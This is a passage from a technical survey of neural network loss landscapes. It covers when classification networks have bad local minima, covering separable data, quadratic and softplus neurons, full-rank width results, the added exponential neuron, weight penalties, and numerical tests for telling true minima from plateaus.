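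Kazemipour and colleagues add a trainable multiple of |x|² to the output, which relaxes the condition further. Their argument also works for a smooth hinge loss, where it shows that N is zero at every local minimum. If some function xᵀAx − c classifies every example correctly, N can be zero only when all the slopes are zero. So with more than d neurons, the only requirement on the data is that such a function exists. The eight points meet this requirement, and their bad minimum is no longer a minimum because the loss has a non-zero derivative there with respect to the new weight.

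### The same data with different neurons

Two points on a line show that the data conditions depend on the neuron. Let x = 1 be positive and x = −2 negative. The classes are linearly separable, so the separable theorem rules out bad local minima for softplus neurons. Quadratic neurons have one at w = 0 with positive output weights, because G(w) = w² − 4w² = −3w². With one neuron, a = 1, and the seventh-power hinge, moving w from zero changes the total loss as follows:

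| Neuron | Output at x = 1 when w = 0.1 | Output at x = −2 when w = 0.1 | Total loss at w = 0 | Total loss at w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, a₀ = −log 2 | 0.051 | −0.095 | 2 | 1.19 |
| Quadratic, a₀ = 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 2 | 2.25 |

The softplus neuron has a positive slope at zero, so the two outputs move in opposite directions. The quadratic neuron has zero slope there, and its output grows faster on the example that should be negative. The network could classify both points correctly by computing 5/2 − x², but that requires a negative output weight.

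Proposition 5 of Liang and colleagues covers all twice-differentiable, strongly convex neurons with their minimum at z = 0. In its data, positive examples lie between 2 and 3 and negative examples between −1 and −½. With probability one, there is a bad local minimum where the training error is at least the smaller class's share of the examples. Its output weights are negative because every positive example has a larger square than every negative one.

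This failure depends on the neurons having no inner offset. Appending a constant coordinate turns the two points into (1, 1) and (−2, 1), and N becomes a positive multiple of the matrix with rows (−3, 3) and (3, 0), whose eigenvalues are about 1.85 and −4.85. By Proposition 12, three quadratic neurons with offsets therefore have no bad local minimum on these data. In general, offsets allow the two ellipsoids to have any center. Any linearly separable classes then satisfy the condition, but the eight points still do not.

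#### Sigmoid neurons

The separable theorem covers sigmoid neurons, but the subspace theorem does not. Proposition 4 gives a counterexample for any neuron where σ(z) + σ(−z) is constant, such as tanh or the logistic function. The positive examples are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the negative examples at (0, 1) and (0, −1), with equal numbers at opposite points. This is XOR rotated by 45 degrees, so the data meet the conditions of the subspace theorem.

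For any weights of a network with one hidden layer and no inner offsets,

f(x) + f(−x) = 2a₀ + cΣⱼaⱼ,

which does not depend on x. At wⱼ = 0 the output is constant, and in the tangent bound the contributions of each opposite pair add up to a constant, so the neurons have no effect on the bound. With the best a₀, this point is a local minimum, and it misclassifies at least one whole class.

But the identity also shows that no choice of weights lets this network classify all the data correctly. Correct classification would require the two positive outputs to add up to at least zero and the two negative outputs to less than zero, but the two sums are equal. The minimum is therefore global, and Liang and colleagues' example shows a limit on what the network can represent. The minimum becomes a bad local minimum in the narrower sense if g has two threshold neurons that detect x₁ ≥ t₁ and −x₁ ≥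 t₂, with both thresholds set to 2. Both neurons are off on all four points and stay off after small changes, but lowering the thresholds to ½ would let the network classify every point correctly.

Liang and colleagues show that a random sample of 2n examples from the four points has the required balance with probability above 1/(n + 1)². For 100 examples, this bound is 0.04%, while the actual probability is about 0.6%. A network with eight softplus neurons has no bad local minima on these points, which is also true for XOR.

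### One input with two labels

An input x that appears with both labels makes zero training error impossible. If it has k positive and m negative copies, any classifier mislabels at least min(k, m) of them. Such data fail every condition above. No vector u can make both u·x and −u·x positive, and x lies in both class subspaces. Giving one positive copy and one negative copy a multiplier of 1 each makes N zero, so the exact condition for quadratic neurons fails.

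The proofs also fail, because they work by showing that the loss has zero slope at every training example. For an input that appears with both labels, the output would have to be both at least z₀ and at most −z₀, which is impossible. The loss is instead lowest at an output between these values. With three positive copies and one negative, for example, the seventh-power hinge loss is lowest at an output of about 0.09, which matches the majority label but is well short of the margin.

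A single conflicting label can also cause errors on other examples. For example, positive examples at 1, 2 and 9 and a negative example at −1 are separable, so softplus networks have no bad local minima on them. Adding a copy of x = 9 with a negative label gives both classes a mean of 4, with a mean square of about 28.7 for the positive class and 41 for the negative class. A network of any width is therefore at a local minimum when its input weights are all zero, its output weights are positive and its output is the best constant. That constant is positive, so the network misclassifies both the conflicting copy and the example at −1, even though one softplus neuron could classify −1 correctly.

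In *Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima*, Liang and colleagues exclude conflicting labels by assuming that some weights classify every example correctly. They justify this assumption by observing that networks usually reach zero training error by the end of training. When labels conflict, a reasonable goal is instead the lowest achievable training error, but the examples at 9 and −1 show that the theorem for separable data does not extend to this goal without further conditions.

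### Exact conditions for other neurons

In 2018, Liang and colleagues left open the exact data condition for non-quadratic neurons. A literature search up to late 2026 found no extension of Proposition 12 to classification with these neurons.

With one-dimensional inputs, softplus neurons and a convex smooth hinge loss, every local minimum has zero training error for every g exactly when one threshold separates the classes. The threshold need not be at zero.

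- **If a threshold separates the classes:** At a local minimum, the derivative with respect to a₀ gives both classes the same total slope. If w is not zero, the derivative with respect to a gives them the same slope-weighted average of σ(wx). This is impossible unless all slopes are zero, because σ(wx) is monotonic in x and therefore also separates the classes. If w is zero, Lemma 1 gives the classes the same slope-weighted average of x, which is impossible for the same reason.
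- **If no threshold does:** Either some input has both labels, or an example of one class lies between two of the other. Zero error is impossible in the first case, and Proposition 11 supplies a bad local minimum in the second.

In higher dimensions, bad local minima can also occur at non-zero input weights. If all neurons have the same weight vector w, the factors σ(w·xᵢ), σ′(w·xᵢ) and σ″(w·xᵢ) vary between examples, and the corresponding equations depend on the shape of the neuron. For quadratic neurons, σ″ is constant, so a single matrix N covers every w. An exact condition for softplus neurons would have to cover every w, but Proposition 11 tests only w = 0.

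The negative results for regression are broader. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) disproves a classical claim that a sigmoid network with one hidden layer and at least as many neurons as examples has no suboptimal local minima under squared loss. Its main theorem shows that for almost any inputs, some choice of target values produces a suboptimal local minimum. The theorem covers softplus, tanh and most other smooth activations, at any depth and at any width with at least two neurons in the last hidden layer.

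This theorem requires the number of examples n to be large relative to the input dimension d. Sun and colleagues give the condition as n > d² + 3d/2, which for 784 pixels means more than 615,832 examples, about ten times the size of the MNIST training set. The targets also form a set of zero volume, so the theorem does not show that labels of ±1 can produce such minima. For sigmoid neurons and one-dimensional inputs, Ding and colleagues find a set of targets with positive volume, given at least five examples and as many neurons as examples. Their result concerns squared loss and does not settle the case of binary labels.

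Sun and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was unknown whether choosing the labels, for example by label smoothing, could eliminate these minima. *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (2026), which also studies regression, classifies every critical point for cubic neurons that learn an affine function (a linear function plus an offset). When there are fewer neurons than input dimensions, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite weights make it exactly zero.

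## Guarantees from wide layers or an added neuron

When the classes are neither linearly separable nor in different subspaces, a guarantee has to come from the network's design. One approach makes a layer so wide that the gradient is almost never zero while the network still misclassifies an example. Another adds one special neuron to an otherwise unchanged network. Neither approach needs the labels to follow a pattern, but each has exceptions or requires extra conditions.

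### Full rank on three examples

Take the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1, which no threshold separates. The network has two softplus neurons, f(x) = a₀ + a₁σ(w₁x) + a₂σ(w₂x), with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The derivatives of its three outputs with respect to a₀, a₁ and a₂ are:

| Weight | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a₁ | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| a₂ | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

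These are three rows of the derivative matrix G, which has one column for each example. As before, sᵢ is the slope of the loss on example i. Write qᵢ = sᵢyᵢ. The gradient of the training loss is −(1/n)Gq, so at a critical point each row gives an equation:

- q₁ + q₂ + q₃ = 0
- 0.31q₁ + 0.69q₂ + 1.31q₃ = 0
- 1.31q₁ + 0.69q₂ + 0.31q₃ = 0

Subtracting one of the last two equations from the other gives q₁ = q₃, and the equation for a₀ then gives q₂ = −2q₁. Adding the last two equations leaves 0.48q₁ = 0, so all three slopes are zero. With a smooth hinge loss, this means every example is correct by the margin. Solving the equations does not require the labels, so the same weights would work for any labeling.

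The argument requires the three rows to be independent, which in this network is true exactly when w₁ and w₂ are different and both non-zero. The exceptions form three lines in the (w₁, w₂) plane, which have zero area.

Nguyen and Hein prove a general version for n distinct inputs and a hidden layer of at least n − 1 neurons with inner offsets, where σ is analytic and increasing, like tanh or softplus. The layer's outputs, with a constant 1 appended, then have rank n except on a set of weights with zero volume. The proof has two parts:

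1. Some weights give rank n. Choose a direction along which all the inputs have different positions, and turn each neuron into a steep step located at one of the examples. The matrix of outputs then approaches one that row operations make triangular, with a non-zero determinant.
2. The determinant is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function can be zero only on a set of zero volume unless it is zero everywhere.

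### A bad local minimum where the rank drops

A bad local minimum can lie in the exceptional set. In the three-example network with the fourth-power hinge, setting w₁ = w₂ = 0 and a₁ = a₂ = −1 makes the output the same on all three examples. The best constant output is about 0.115, which requires a₀ ≈ 1.50. It misclassifies the example at 0, and the total loss is about 2.77.

No small change to the parameters lowers this loss. While both output weights stay negative, f is a concave function of x, so f(0) is at least the average of f(−1) and f(1). Fitting the labels requires f(0) to be below that average, and the constant function 0.115 has the lowest loss of any concave function on these examples. With positive output weights, and with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the network could classify all three examples correctly.

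This bad minimum, like the one for the eight points in the plane, exists at any width and with inner offsets. It also exists for the squared loss, where the best constant is 1/3.

"Full rank for almost all weights" is therefore a weak guarantee. It implies that every bad critical point lies in the zero-volume set of weights where full rank fails. But for an analytic network with squared loss, the set of all critical points already has zero volume unless the loss is constant, so full rank could fail at every critical point.

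The oldest result of this kind is by Yu and Chen (1995). Nguyen and Hein report it as showing that every local minimum is global in a network with one hidden layer of n − 1 neurons. Ding and colleagues later disproved this claim for sigmoid neurons, and the three examples disprove it for softplus neurons at any width of at least two.

### Rank conditions in deep networks

Nguyen and Hein prove that a critical point of a network with several hidden layers is a global minimum under two conditions. The first is that the outputs of one hidden layer, with a constant 1 appended, have rank n. The gradient for the next layer's weights can then be zero only if the error signals in that next layer are zero. The second is that all later weight matrices have full column rank, which makes the errors at the output zero too.

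The rank of the features depends on the weights, so a condition on width would be preferable. Nguyen and Hein try to provide one in their main theorem, which requires a layer of at least n − 1 neurons, full column rank in the later weight matrices as before, and a non-singular Hessian with respect to the next layer's weights, possibly together with those of some later layers.

The condition on the Hessian is very restrictive. If the wide layer has n or more neurons, its outputs and the constant form a matrix with n rows and at least n + 1 columns. Some change to the next layer's weights then leaves that layer's output the same on every training example. The loss is flat in that direction, so the Hessian is singular and no critical point meets the condition. With exactly n − 1 neurons, the Hessian can be non-singular only if the features already have rank n. The main theorem therefore covers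 no cases beyond those covered by the simpler result.

Nguyen and Hein suggest that singular Hessians may be rare, because adding a random linear function to a smooth loss almost always removes them. But the sum is no longer a network's loss, and their theorem does not apply to it. Without the added function, every critical point has a singular Hessian when the layer has n or more neurons.

The simpler result also needs a layer of at least n − 1 neurons. Nguyen and Hein cite two wide networks used in practice, one with 10,000 hidden neurons for 50,000 examples and one with 400,000 for 1.1 million, but both have far fewer than n − 1.

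For narrower layers, another theorem requires linear separability instead of rank n. It assumes increasing activation functions and a squared hinge loss summed over one output per class. Under these assumptions, a critical point is a global minimum if, at that point, some layer's features are linearly separable and all weight matrices after the next one have full column rank.

Like the proof for linearly separable classes, this proof uses the signs of the error signals. It is complete if the separable layer feeds directly into the outputs, or if there is a single output and one layer in between. For other networks it has a gap, because a neuron is chosen to make a certain product non-zero, but that neuron's slopes are then inserted into the product and may make it zero. Error signals from several neurons can still cancel, as they can in Gori and Tesi's argument when there are several outputs.

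### Fewer neurons by counting input weights

The results so far take their n equations from the output weights of a layer, so they need about n neurons. Each neuron also has d input weights, which Soudry and Carmon use to reduce the width to n/d.

In a leaky ReLU network, the derivative of f(xᵢ) with respect to wⱼ is aⱼ times neuron j's slope on example i times xᵢ. If we absorb aⱼ into the neuron's weights, each example has a column of Md numbers, the products of its M slopes and d coordinates. When Md ≥ n, the n columns can be linearly independent, but the slopes must differ enough between examples.

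Leaky ReLU slopes alone do not guarantee this. If every neuron has positive input on every example, all slopes are 1 and the rank is at most d. A leaky ReLU network of any width can therefore get stuck at the best linear fit.

Soudry and Carmon prevent this with random noise. They multiply each neuron's output on each example by a separate random number that stays fixed during training. For each pattern of positive and negative neuron inputs, the rank is n with probability one. There are finitely many patterns, so with probability one the rank is n for all of them. Then no exceptional weights remain, and every differentiable local minimum has zero loss.

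Absorbing aⱼ into the weights is not valid when aⱼ is zero, but the short proof of Lemma 1 gives the same equation for neurons with zero output weight.

The guarantee applies to the network with the noise. Removing the noise after training changes the outputs, so the network may misclassify some training examples. Soudry and Carmon describe the noise as only a proof strategy and do not expect it to reduce the training error on realistic data. For deeper networks, they require the product of the last two hidden layers' widths to be at least n. Their result then covers training that perturbs the weights slightly at random and then updates only the last two weight layers.

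Karhadkar and colleagues' result requires no noise, but for ordinary ReLUs it covers most activation patterns, not all. A ReLU's slope is 1 or 0, so the pattern of active neurons largely determines the rank of G. If two examples each activate no neurons, their columns in G are identical, with a 1 for a₀ and zeros elsewhere, so the rank is below n.

The bad local minimum with all neurons off is possible at any width. Among all conceivable on-off patterns for 60,000 examples and 77 neurons, fewer than one in 10¹⁸ leave any example without an active neuron. But this count treats all patterns as equally likely, and training may produce some more often than others.

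### Full rank in transformers

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) extends the rank result to many modern networks, including a version of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The network must be analytic, and the inputs must come from a distribution with a density. For one layer, the derivatives of all outputs with respect to that layer's weights must have full rank on at least one set of inputs, for almost all weights. Under these conditions, Wang shows that these derivatives have full rank for almost all weights and almost all datasets, after an arbitrarily small rescaling of the layers.

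If the last feedforward block has more than nd neurons, then for squared loss every critical point outside a set of weights with zero volume is a global minimum. The factor d appears because each output, like each input, has d coordinates, so there are nd numbers to match. This result is similar to the one for the three-example network and has the same gap.

Wang also gives an inequality that measures how useful full rank is at a given point:

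|gradient|² ≥ (2μ/n)·L,

where L is half the mean squared error and μ is the smallest eigenvalue of GᵀG. If μ is positive, a zero gradient implies zero loss. If μ is tiny, the gradient can be tiny while the loss is still large.

In the three-example network, if only a₀, a₁ and a₂ can change, μ is about 0.009 at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, and about 0.000001 at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = −0.1. The rank is 3 at both points, but a rank of 3 gives almost no control over the loss near the exceptional lines.

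The table compares the widths for 60,000 examples with 784 input coordinates.

| Result | Neurons | Where every critical point or local minimum is global |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and Chen | 59,999 | Claimed for all local minima, but false in general |
| Nguyen and Hein | 59,999 in one layer | Critical points where the features have rank n and later weight matrices have full column rank |
| Soudry and Carmon | 77 | Differentiable local minima of the network with noise |
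| Karhadkar and colleagues | At least 77 | Differentiable local minima in most activation regions |
| Wang | More than 47,040,000 | Critical points outside a set of zero volume, with 784 outputs |

The entry for Karhadkar and colleagues is only a lower bound, because G can have rank n only if there are at least as many weights as examples. The subspace theorem requires 600 neurons for 60,000 examples in its more favorable case, but it covers every local minimum without noise.

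### One exponential neuron

*Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima*, by Liang and colleagues, covers every local minimum and puts no condition on the width. It starts from any network f and trains

f(x) + a·exp(w·x + b)

on the total loss plus a penalty λa²/2, with λ > 0. For 784 input coordinates, the new neuron adds 786 weights. The original network can have any depth and any neurons. The loss is a smooth hinge.

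**The neuron is off at every local minimum.** At a critical point, the derivatives with respect to a and b give

Σᵢ qᵢ exp(w·xᵢ + b) = λa and a·Σᵢ qᵢ exp(w·xᵢ + b) = 0.

The same sum appears in both equations because the exponential is its own derivative. Together they give λa² = 0, so a = 0.

**Every slope is zero.** This part takes four steps:

1. As in the short proof of Lemma 1, the equation for a holds for all nearby values of w, because w does not affect the loss while a is zero. For every small vector u, Σᵢ qᵢ exp(w·xᵢ + b)·exp(u·xᵢ) = 0.
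2. This expression is zero for all small u, so all its derivatives at u = 0 are zero as well. The derivative of order p gives Σᵢ qᵢ exp(w·xᵢ + b)(u·xᵢ)^p = 0, for every p and every u.
3. Sums of such powers produce every polynomial P, so Σᵢ qᵢ exp(w·xᵢ + b)P(xᵢ) = 0.
4. If no input has both labels, some polynomial satisfies yᵢP(xᵢ) ≥ 1 on every example. With this P, every term of the sum is a slope sᵢ times a positive number. The terms add up to zero, so every slope is zero.

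Liang and colleagues reach the equation in step 2 differently, by changing w by a small amount ε and a by only e^(−1/ε).

This argument is closely related to the rank argument. At a single value of w, the derivative with respect to a gives only one row of G. But w can vary without changing the loss, and the rows from nearby values of w together have rank n, so one neuron can provide the same rank as a wide layer.

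For example, the bad local minimum of the three-example network is no longer a local minimum once the neuron is added. At that point, q is proportional to (1, −2, 1), so the sum in step 1 is proportional to e^u + e^(−u) − 2, which is positive for every nonzero u. With λ = 1 and the new neuron starting at a = w = b = 0, moving to a = 0.05 and w = 0.5, and lowering a₀ by 0.05 to compensate, reduces the total, including the penalty, from 2.773 to 2.745.

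### The assumption that remains

Liang and colleagues assume that some weights of the original network classify every example correctly. They need this assumption only to rule out the same input appearing with two labels. If the data has no such conflicts, steps 1 to 4 work for any f, even one much too small for the task.

If f cannot bring every example past the margin, the new loss has no local minima, and the theorem is only vacuously true. For example, if f is a single constant and the data is XOR, no constant classifies the data correctly, so no setting of the constant, a, w and b is a local minimum.

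The conference version of the paper adds that at least one local minimum exists under the assumption. This requires a network that can scale its outputs, such as one with a linear output layer. A network whose outputs never exceed 0.5 in absolute value can classify every example correctly without giving any of them a margin above 1, and then the new loss again has no local minima.

Liang and colleagues show that if the loss is convex, every local minimum has the lowest possible training error even when the data contain conflicting labels. At a local minimum, the slopes of the loss over all copies of an input must cancel, so the network predicts the label that most of the copies have. In the earlier example with both labels at x = 9, adding an exponential neuron removes the local minimum that also misclassified x = −1.

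A power, a(w·x + b)^p, can replace the exponential if some polynomial of degree at most p classifies the data. Degree n is always enough. Another version puts one exponential neuron in each layer of an ordinary feedforward network, with no direct connection from input to output, but it requires differentiable neurons.

A direction that lowers the loss may exist but be hard to find. Liang and colleagues show that if the classifying polynomial has degree p, a point must pass a test on derivatives up to order 2p before one can conclude that it is a global minimum. For linearly separable data, the gradient and Hessian are enough. The three-example data need a polynomial of degree 2, so the test goes up to order 4.

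### Several classes and other losses

*Elimination of All Bad Local Minima in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi and Kaelbling, 2020) extends the theorem to networks with several outputs. Each output gets its own exponential neuron, and the penalty is λ times the sum of these neurons' squared output weights. With ten classes and 784 input coordinates, the added neurons have 7,860 weights in total.

The loss can be any differentiable function that is convex in the outputs, such as the squared loss, cross-entropy or the squared hinge. At every local minimum of the new loss, the added neurons contribute nothing to the output, and the original weights are a global minimum of the original loss. The proof again uses the freedom to move w and b while a is zero.

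A global minimum of the loss need not have zero training error, as the squared-loss examples showed. Kawaguchi and Kaelbling therefore prove a second theorem for data in which each input has only one target. For such data, every example at a local minimum has the lowest loss that any output could give it, so the network classifies all examples correctly if the loss is suitable for classification.

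No finite output minimizes the cross-entropy loss on an example with a definite label. The new loss, like the logistic loss in the subspace theorem, therefore has no local minima on data without conflicting labels.

### Paths to infinity

Removing a local minimum does not guarantee that training will then reach a useful solution. The loss may keep falling forever as the weights grow without bound. Kawaguchi and Kaelbling prove that the added neuron makes this possible. If the original weights are held at any setting that is not a global minimum, the new loss has no local minimum in a, w and b. They also show that the original weights can stay stuck because their gradient is zero whatever the added neuron does.

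Dead ReLUs provide an example. Let x = −1 have the label +1 and x = 1 the label −1. The original network is

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + a₂·max(0, w₂x + b₂).

The network can represent f(x) = −x, which classifies both points correctly and has zero loss under the cubic hinge max(z + 1, 0)³. If training starts instead at w₁ = w₂ = 0 and b₁ = b₂ = −1, both neurons are off on both points, and the total loss is 2.

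Now add the exponential neuron with λ = 1, and let a = e^(−T), w = −T and b = 0. As T grows, this happens:

| T | a | w | Output at x = −1 | Output at x = 1 | Total with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | −1 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −2 | 1 | 0.018 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.050 | −3 | 1 | 0.0025 | 1.009 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | −5 | 1 | 0.00005 | 1.0002 |

The total keeps falling toward 1 but never reaches it. The output at x = 1 stays positive, so that point is misclassified all along the path and the training error remains one half. The ReLUs receive no gradient because they are off on both points.

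The exponential neuron cannot do better along another path. Its output has the same sign for every input, so it shifts the network's outputs at both points in the same direction. One point needs a higher output and the other a lower one, so the total cannot fall to 1 or below while the ReLUs are off. By T = 5, the total can fall by less than 0.0002 more, and training would appear to have stopped at a bad local minimum.

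Kawaguchi and Kaelbling give a similar example in which the total falls from 16 toward 8. In another, with a single training point, the loss falls to zero in the limit. The network with the added neuron then classifies the point correctly, but the original network still does not.

The added neuron can also help the original weights move from a point where their gradient is zero. While a is not zero, the neuron changes the slopes of the loss, which may make that gradient non-zero. This doesn't work for dead ReLUs, because their derivatives are zero whatever the slopes are.

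Kawaguchi and Kaelbling recommend restarting training when the added weights grow too large. They tested this on a small convolutional network with two datasets of handwritten characters, restarting when the norms of a, b and the input weights added up to 7 or more. The added neurons improved the final training loss on Semeion, a set of digits, but made little difference on KMNIST, a set of Japanese characters, unless combined with restarts.

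### Penalizing every weight

To address this problem, *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks* (Liang, Sun and Srikant, 2019) sets a stricter goal, that the loss should have neither bad local minima nor decreasing paths to infinity. The paper points out that such paths can also occur without added neurons. For example, the loss (xyz − 1)² of a three-layer linear network has no bad local minima. Yet along the path x = −1/k, y = √k, z = 1/k, the loss falls from 4 at k = 1 to 1.002 at k = 100 and approaches 1 as k grows, although its global minimum is 0.

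To prevent this, they penalize every weight, so that the loss goes to infinity whenever the weights do. A penalty can create new bad local minima, as it did for the logistic loss in an earlier example, so the network and the penalty have to fit together. They use at least n + 1 neurons of the form max(0, z)² with inner offsets bⱼ, and add

(λⱼ/3)·(|aⱼ|³ + 2|(wⱼ, bⱼ)|³)

for each neuron j. If the inputs are distinct and the λⱼ are small enough and avoid a set of zero volume, every local minimum has zero training error. The logistic loss is allowed too, because the proof only needs small slopes, not zero ones.

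The proof first shows that some neuron has only zero weights. If neuron j has a nonzero weight at a critical point, λⱼ must be an eigenvalue of a matrix that depends on the n numbers qᵢ, the sign of aⱼ and the examples on which the neuron is active. There are finitely many signs and activation patterns, so the n numbers qᵢ can produce n + 1 independently chosen values of λⱼ only if those values lie in a set of zero volume.

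The idle neuron then has the role of the exponential neuron. Giving it weights of size δ changes both the loss and the penalty by amounts of order δ³. At a local minimum, this implies

|Σᵢ qᵢ max(0, u·xᵢ + v)²| ≤ λⱼ

for every unit vector (u, v). A sum of n + 1 such neurons can classify any distinct inputs correctly. Combining the inequalities with the weights of such a classifier shows that all the slopes are small. If the λⱼ are small enough, no slope is as large as it would be on a misclassified example.

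This theorem also has an exceptional set, but the set contains penalty strengths instead of network weights. The user sets the penalty strengths, and random values avoid the exceptional set with probability one. In the rank theorems, the weights come from training, which could produce exceptional ones.

This guarantee requires a width of n + 1, or 60,001 neurons for 60,000 examples, which is about as many as the wide-layer results need. Liang and colleagues also show that a smaller width is not enough in general, because with the logistic loss and M ≤ n neurons, some datasets have a local minimum with training error of at least 1 − M/n. For 1,000 examples and 600 neurons, this is an error of at least 40%. Their version of the guarantee for deep convolutional networks requires more than nd neurons in the last hidden layer.

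It is also hard to know whether the penalties are small enough. The upper limit depends on the largest margin that a network of this kind, with weights of total length 1, can achieve on the training data. Finding that margin is itself a non-convex problem.

A network again needs far fewer neurons if they are quadratic and some quadratic function classifies the data. The 2019 paper requires 2d + 4 neurons, each with a different λⱼ, regardless of the number of examples. But d + 2 are enough to guarantee an idle neuron, because all active neurons share one matrix with d + 1 eigenvalues, and each active neuron's λⱼ must equal the absolute value of one of them.

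This result holds only for small penalties, though the paper states it for penalties of any size. If every λⱼ is large, setting all the weights to zero gives a local minimum where the network outputs zero on every example.

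## Searching for bad local minima by experiment

Successful training runs, however many, cannot prove that a network has no bad local minima, because one may exist where no run ended. A single verified bad minimum is enough to disprove the claim. Experiments are most useful for networks that no theorem covers, where they can show whether training gets stuck and how often. The experimenter needs a way to tell a local minimum from a point where training is only slow.

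### A numerical test

The usual test has four steps:

1. Train all the weights on the full training set, from many random starts, until the gradient is almost zero. Coetzee and Stonick, in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, required the absolute values of its entries to add up to less than 10⁻¹⁰. *Machine learning landscapes and predictions for patient outcomes* uses a root-mean-square gradient of 10⁻⁶ during the search and 10⁻¹⁰ for the final list of minima.
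2. Discard copies. Exchanging two neurons leaves the network's function unchanged, and so does flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh neuron. With five tanh neurons, each solution has up to 2⁵·5! = 3,840 copies. They all have the same loss, so comparing losses to many digits identifies them.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the Hessian. A clearly negative eigenvalue rules out a local minimum. If all of them are positive and the gradient is small enough, a local minimum lies close by. A zero eigenvalue leaves the question open.
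4. Change the weights slightly and train again. If the loss ends up lower, the point was probably not a local minimum.

How small the gradient must be depends on the curvature. If the loss is nearly quadratic around the point and the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is λ > 0, further training can lower the loss by at most |gradient|²/(2λ). For λ = 0.001, the loss can fall by at most 0.05 if the gradient has length 0.01, and by at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ if it has length 10⁻⁶.

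Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, give a small classifier that passes the test. It has two sigmoid hidden neurons, nine parameters and the logistic loss. The data are ten points in the plane, five in each class. They found these points by running gradient descent on the points' positions until the gradient with respect to the weights vanished. All nine eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive, from 0.0008 to 6.4. The average loss is 0.578, and the network misclassifies six of the ten points.

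Other weights give a loss of 0.382 and two mistakes, so this local minimum is not global. Świrszcz and colleagues do not give weights with zero training error, so it may not be bad in the narrower sense. It does not contradict the theorems, because the data meet neither theorem's conditions. One negative point lies inside the convex hull of the positive ones, and each class spans all three dimensions once the inputs include a constant.

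### Points that look like minima

The most common false positive is a plateau. In *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025) trained the standard XOR network (two sigmoid hidden neurons and a sigmoid output) on squared loss, starting with all weights between 0 and 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.1, every output stayed close to ½ for about 70,000 epochs, which kept the loss near 0.25. The loss then fell toward zero. Anyone who stopped after 50,000 epochs could have mistaken the plateau for a bad local minimum.

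Varying only a few weights can also mislead. Yang and colleagues plotted the loss while varying two of the nine parameters and holding the other seven at their optimal values, then ran gradient descent on just those two. Some paths stopped at losses near 0.25 or 0.5, and one had not reached a solution after millions of epochs. They call these endpoints local minima, but the loss may still fall if the other seven parameters can change.

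Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, in *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*, show this effect in an even smaller XOR network. It has one sigmoid hidden neuron, direct connections from the inputs to a sigmoid output, and seven weights. At one of its critical points, changing any single weight raises the error. But the point is a saddle, because the error falls when several weights change together in the right proportions.

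#### Switched-off neurons

As in the subspace proof, a point where an output weight is zero can pass the Hessian test even though higher-order terms make the loss decrease in some direction. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers report that one such point, which Lisboa and Perantonis had listed as a local minimum of the standard XOR network, is a saddle.

Random perturbations rarely lower the loss, even where a descent direction exists. For XOR with one softplus neuron and the seventh-power hinge, if all weights start at zero and each receives independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.01, the loss falls in only about one trial in 200. Shrinking the perturbation makes the test worse. With a standard deviation of 0.0001, the loss falls in about one trial in 2,000.

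A more reliable check, based on the short proof of Lemma 1, is to keep the output weight at zero, change the neuron's input weights slightly, and recompute the derivative with respect to the output weight. If the derivative is not zero, the original point was not a local minimum. In the XOR example, almost every random change gives a nonzero derivative.

Training on one example at a time can have a similar effect. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers started their network with all weights at exactly zero. Batch training made no progress, but updating after each example, with a learning rate of 0.01 and no momentum, reduced the error to almost zero. The gradients of the four examples are each nonzero but average to zero.

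#### Saturated sigmoids and ReLU kinks

Sigmoid neurons with large inputs can have gradients that are zero only because of rounding. In single precision, the logistic function rounds to exactly 1 for inputs above about 17, and the usual formula for its derivative, σ(1 − σ), then gives exactly zero. In double precision, this happens above about 37. The logistic loss makes such inputs likely because the weights can keep growing as the loss falls. In the ten-point example, the better set of weights includes output weights of about −44 and 46. Świrszcz and colleagues explain that this point isn't a minimum, since training was still moving the weights toward infinity.

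The Hessian may not exist at a local minimum of a ReLU network. Świrszcz and colleagues give a regression example with one ReLU and the points (5, 2), (4, 1), (3, 0), (1, −3) and (−1, 3). The function max(0, x − 3) is a local minimum with a summed squared error of 18, although max(0, −7x − 4) has an error of 14. At x = 3, the neuron's input is zero. The error there is also zero, so the gradient exists, but the second derivatives differ between the two sides of the kink, and the proof therefore checks both. Software that returns a Hessian at this point gives the second derivatives for only one side.

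A useful precaution is to record the smallest absolute input to any neuron on any example. *Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks* (Soudry and Hoffer, 2017) reports this value for ReLU networks trained on random data. The smallest inputs were between 10⁻³ and 1, while the final squared losses were between 10⁻³¹ and 10⁻⁷, so these runs ended away from any kink.

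### Small classifiers that get stuck

Świrszcz and colleagues also measured how often training succeeds on two four-point datasets, XOR and what they call flattened XOR. Flattened XOR has positive examples at (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.6) and negative examples at (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.2). They trained networks with two to seven hidden neurons from random starts, using gradient descent or Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, with gradient descent first and Adam second.

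| Hidden neurons | XOR, ReLU | XOR, sigmoid | Flattened XOR, ReLU | Flattened XOR, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 / 28 | 90 / 79 | 16 / 7 | 62 / 0 |
| 3 | 47 / 52 | 100 / 98 | 33 / 34 | 100 / 0 |
| 4 | 70 / 68 | 100 / 100 | 66 / 50 | 100 / 2 |
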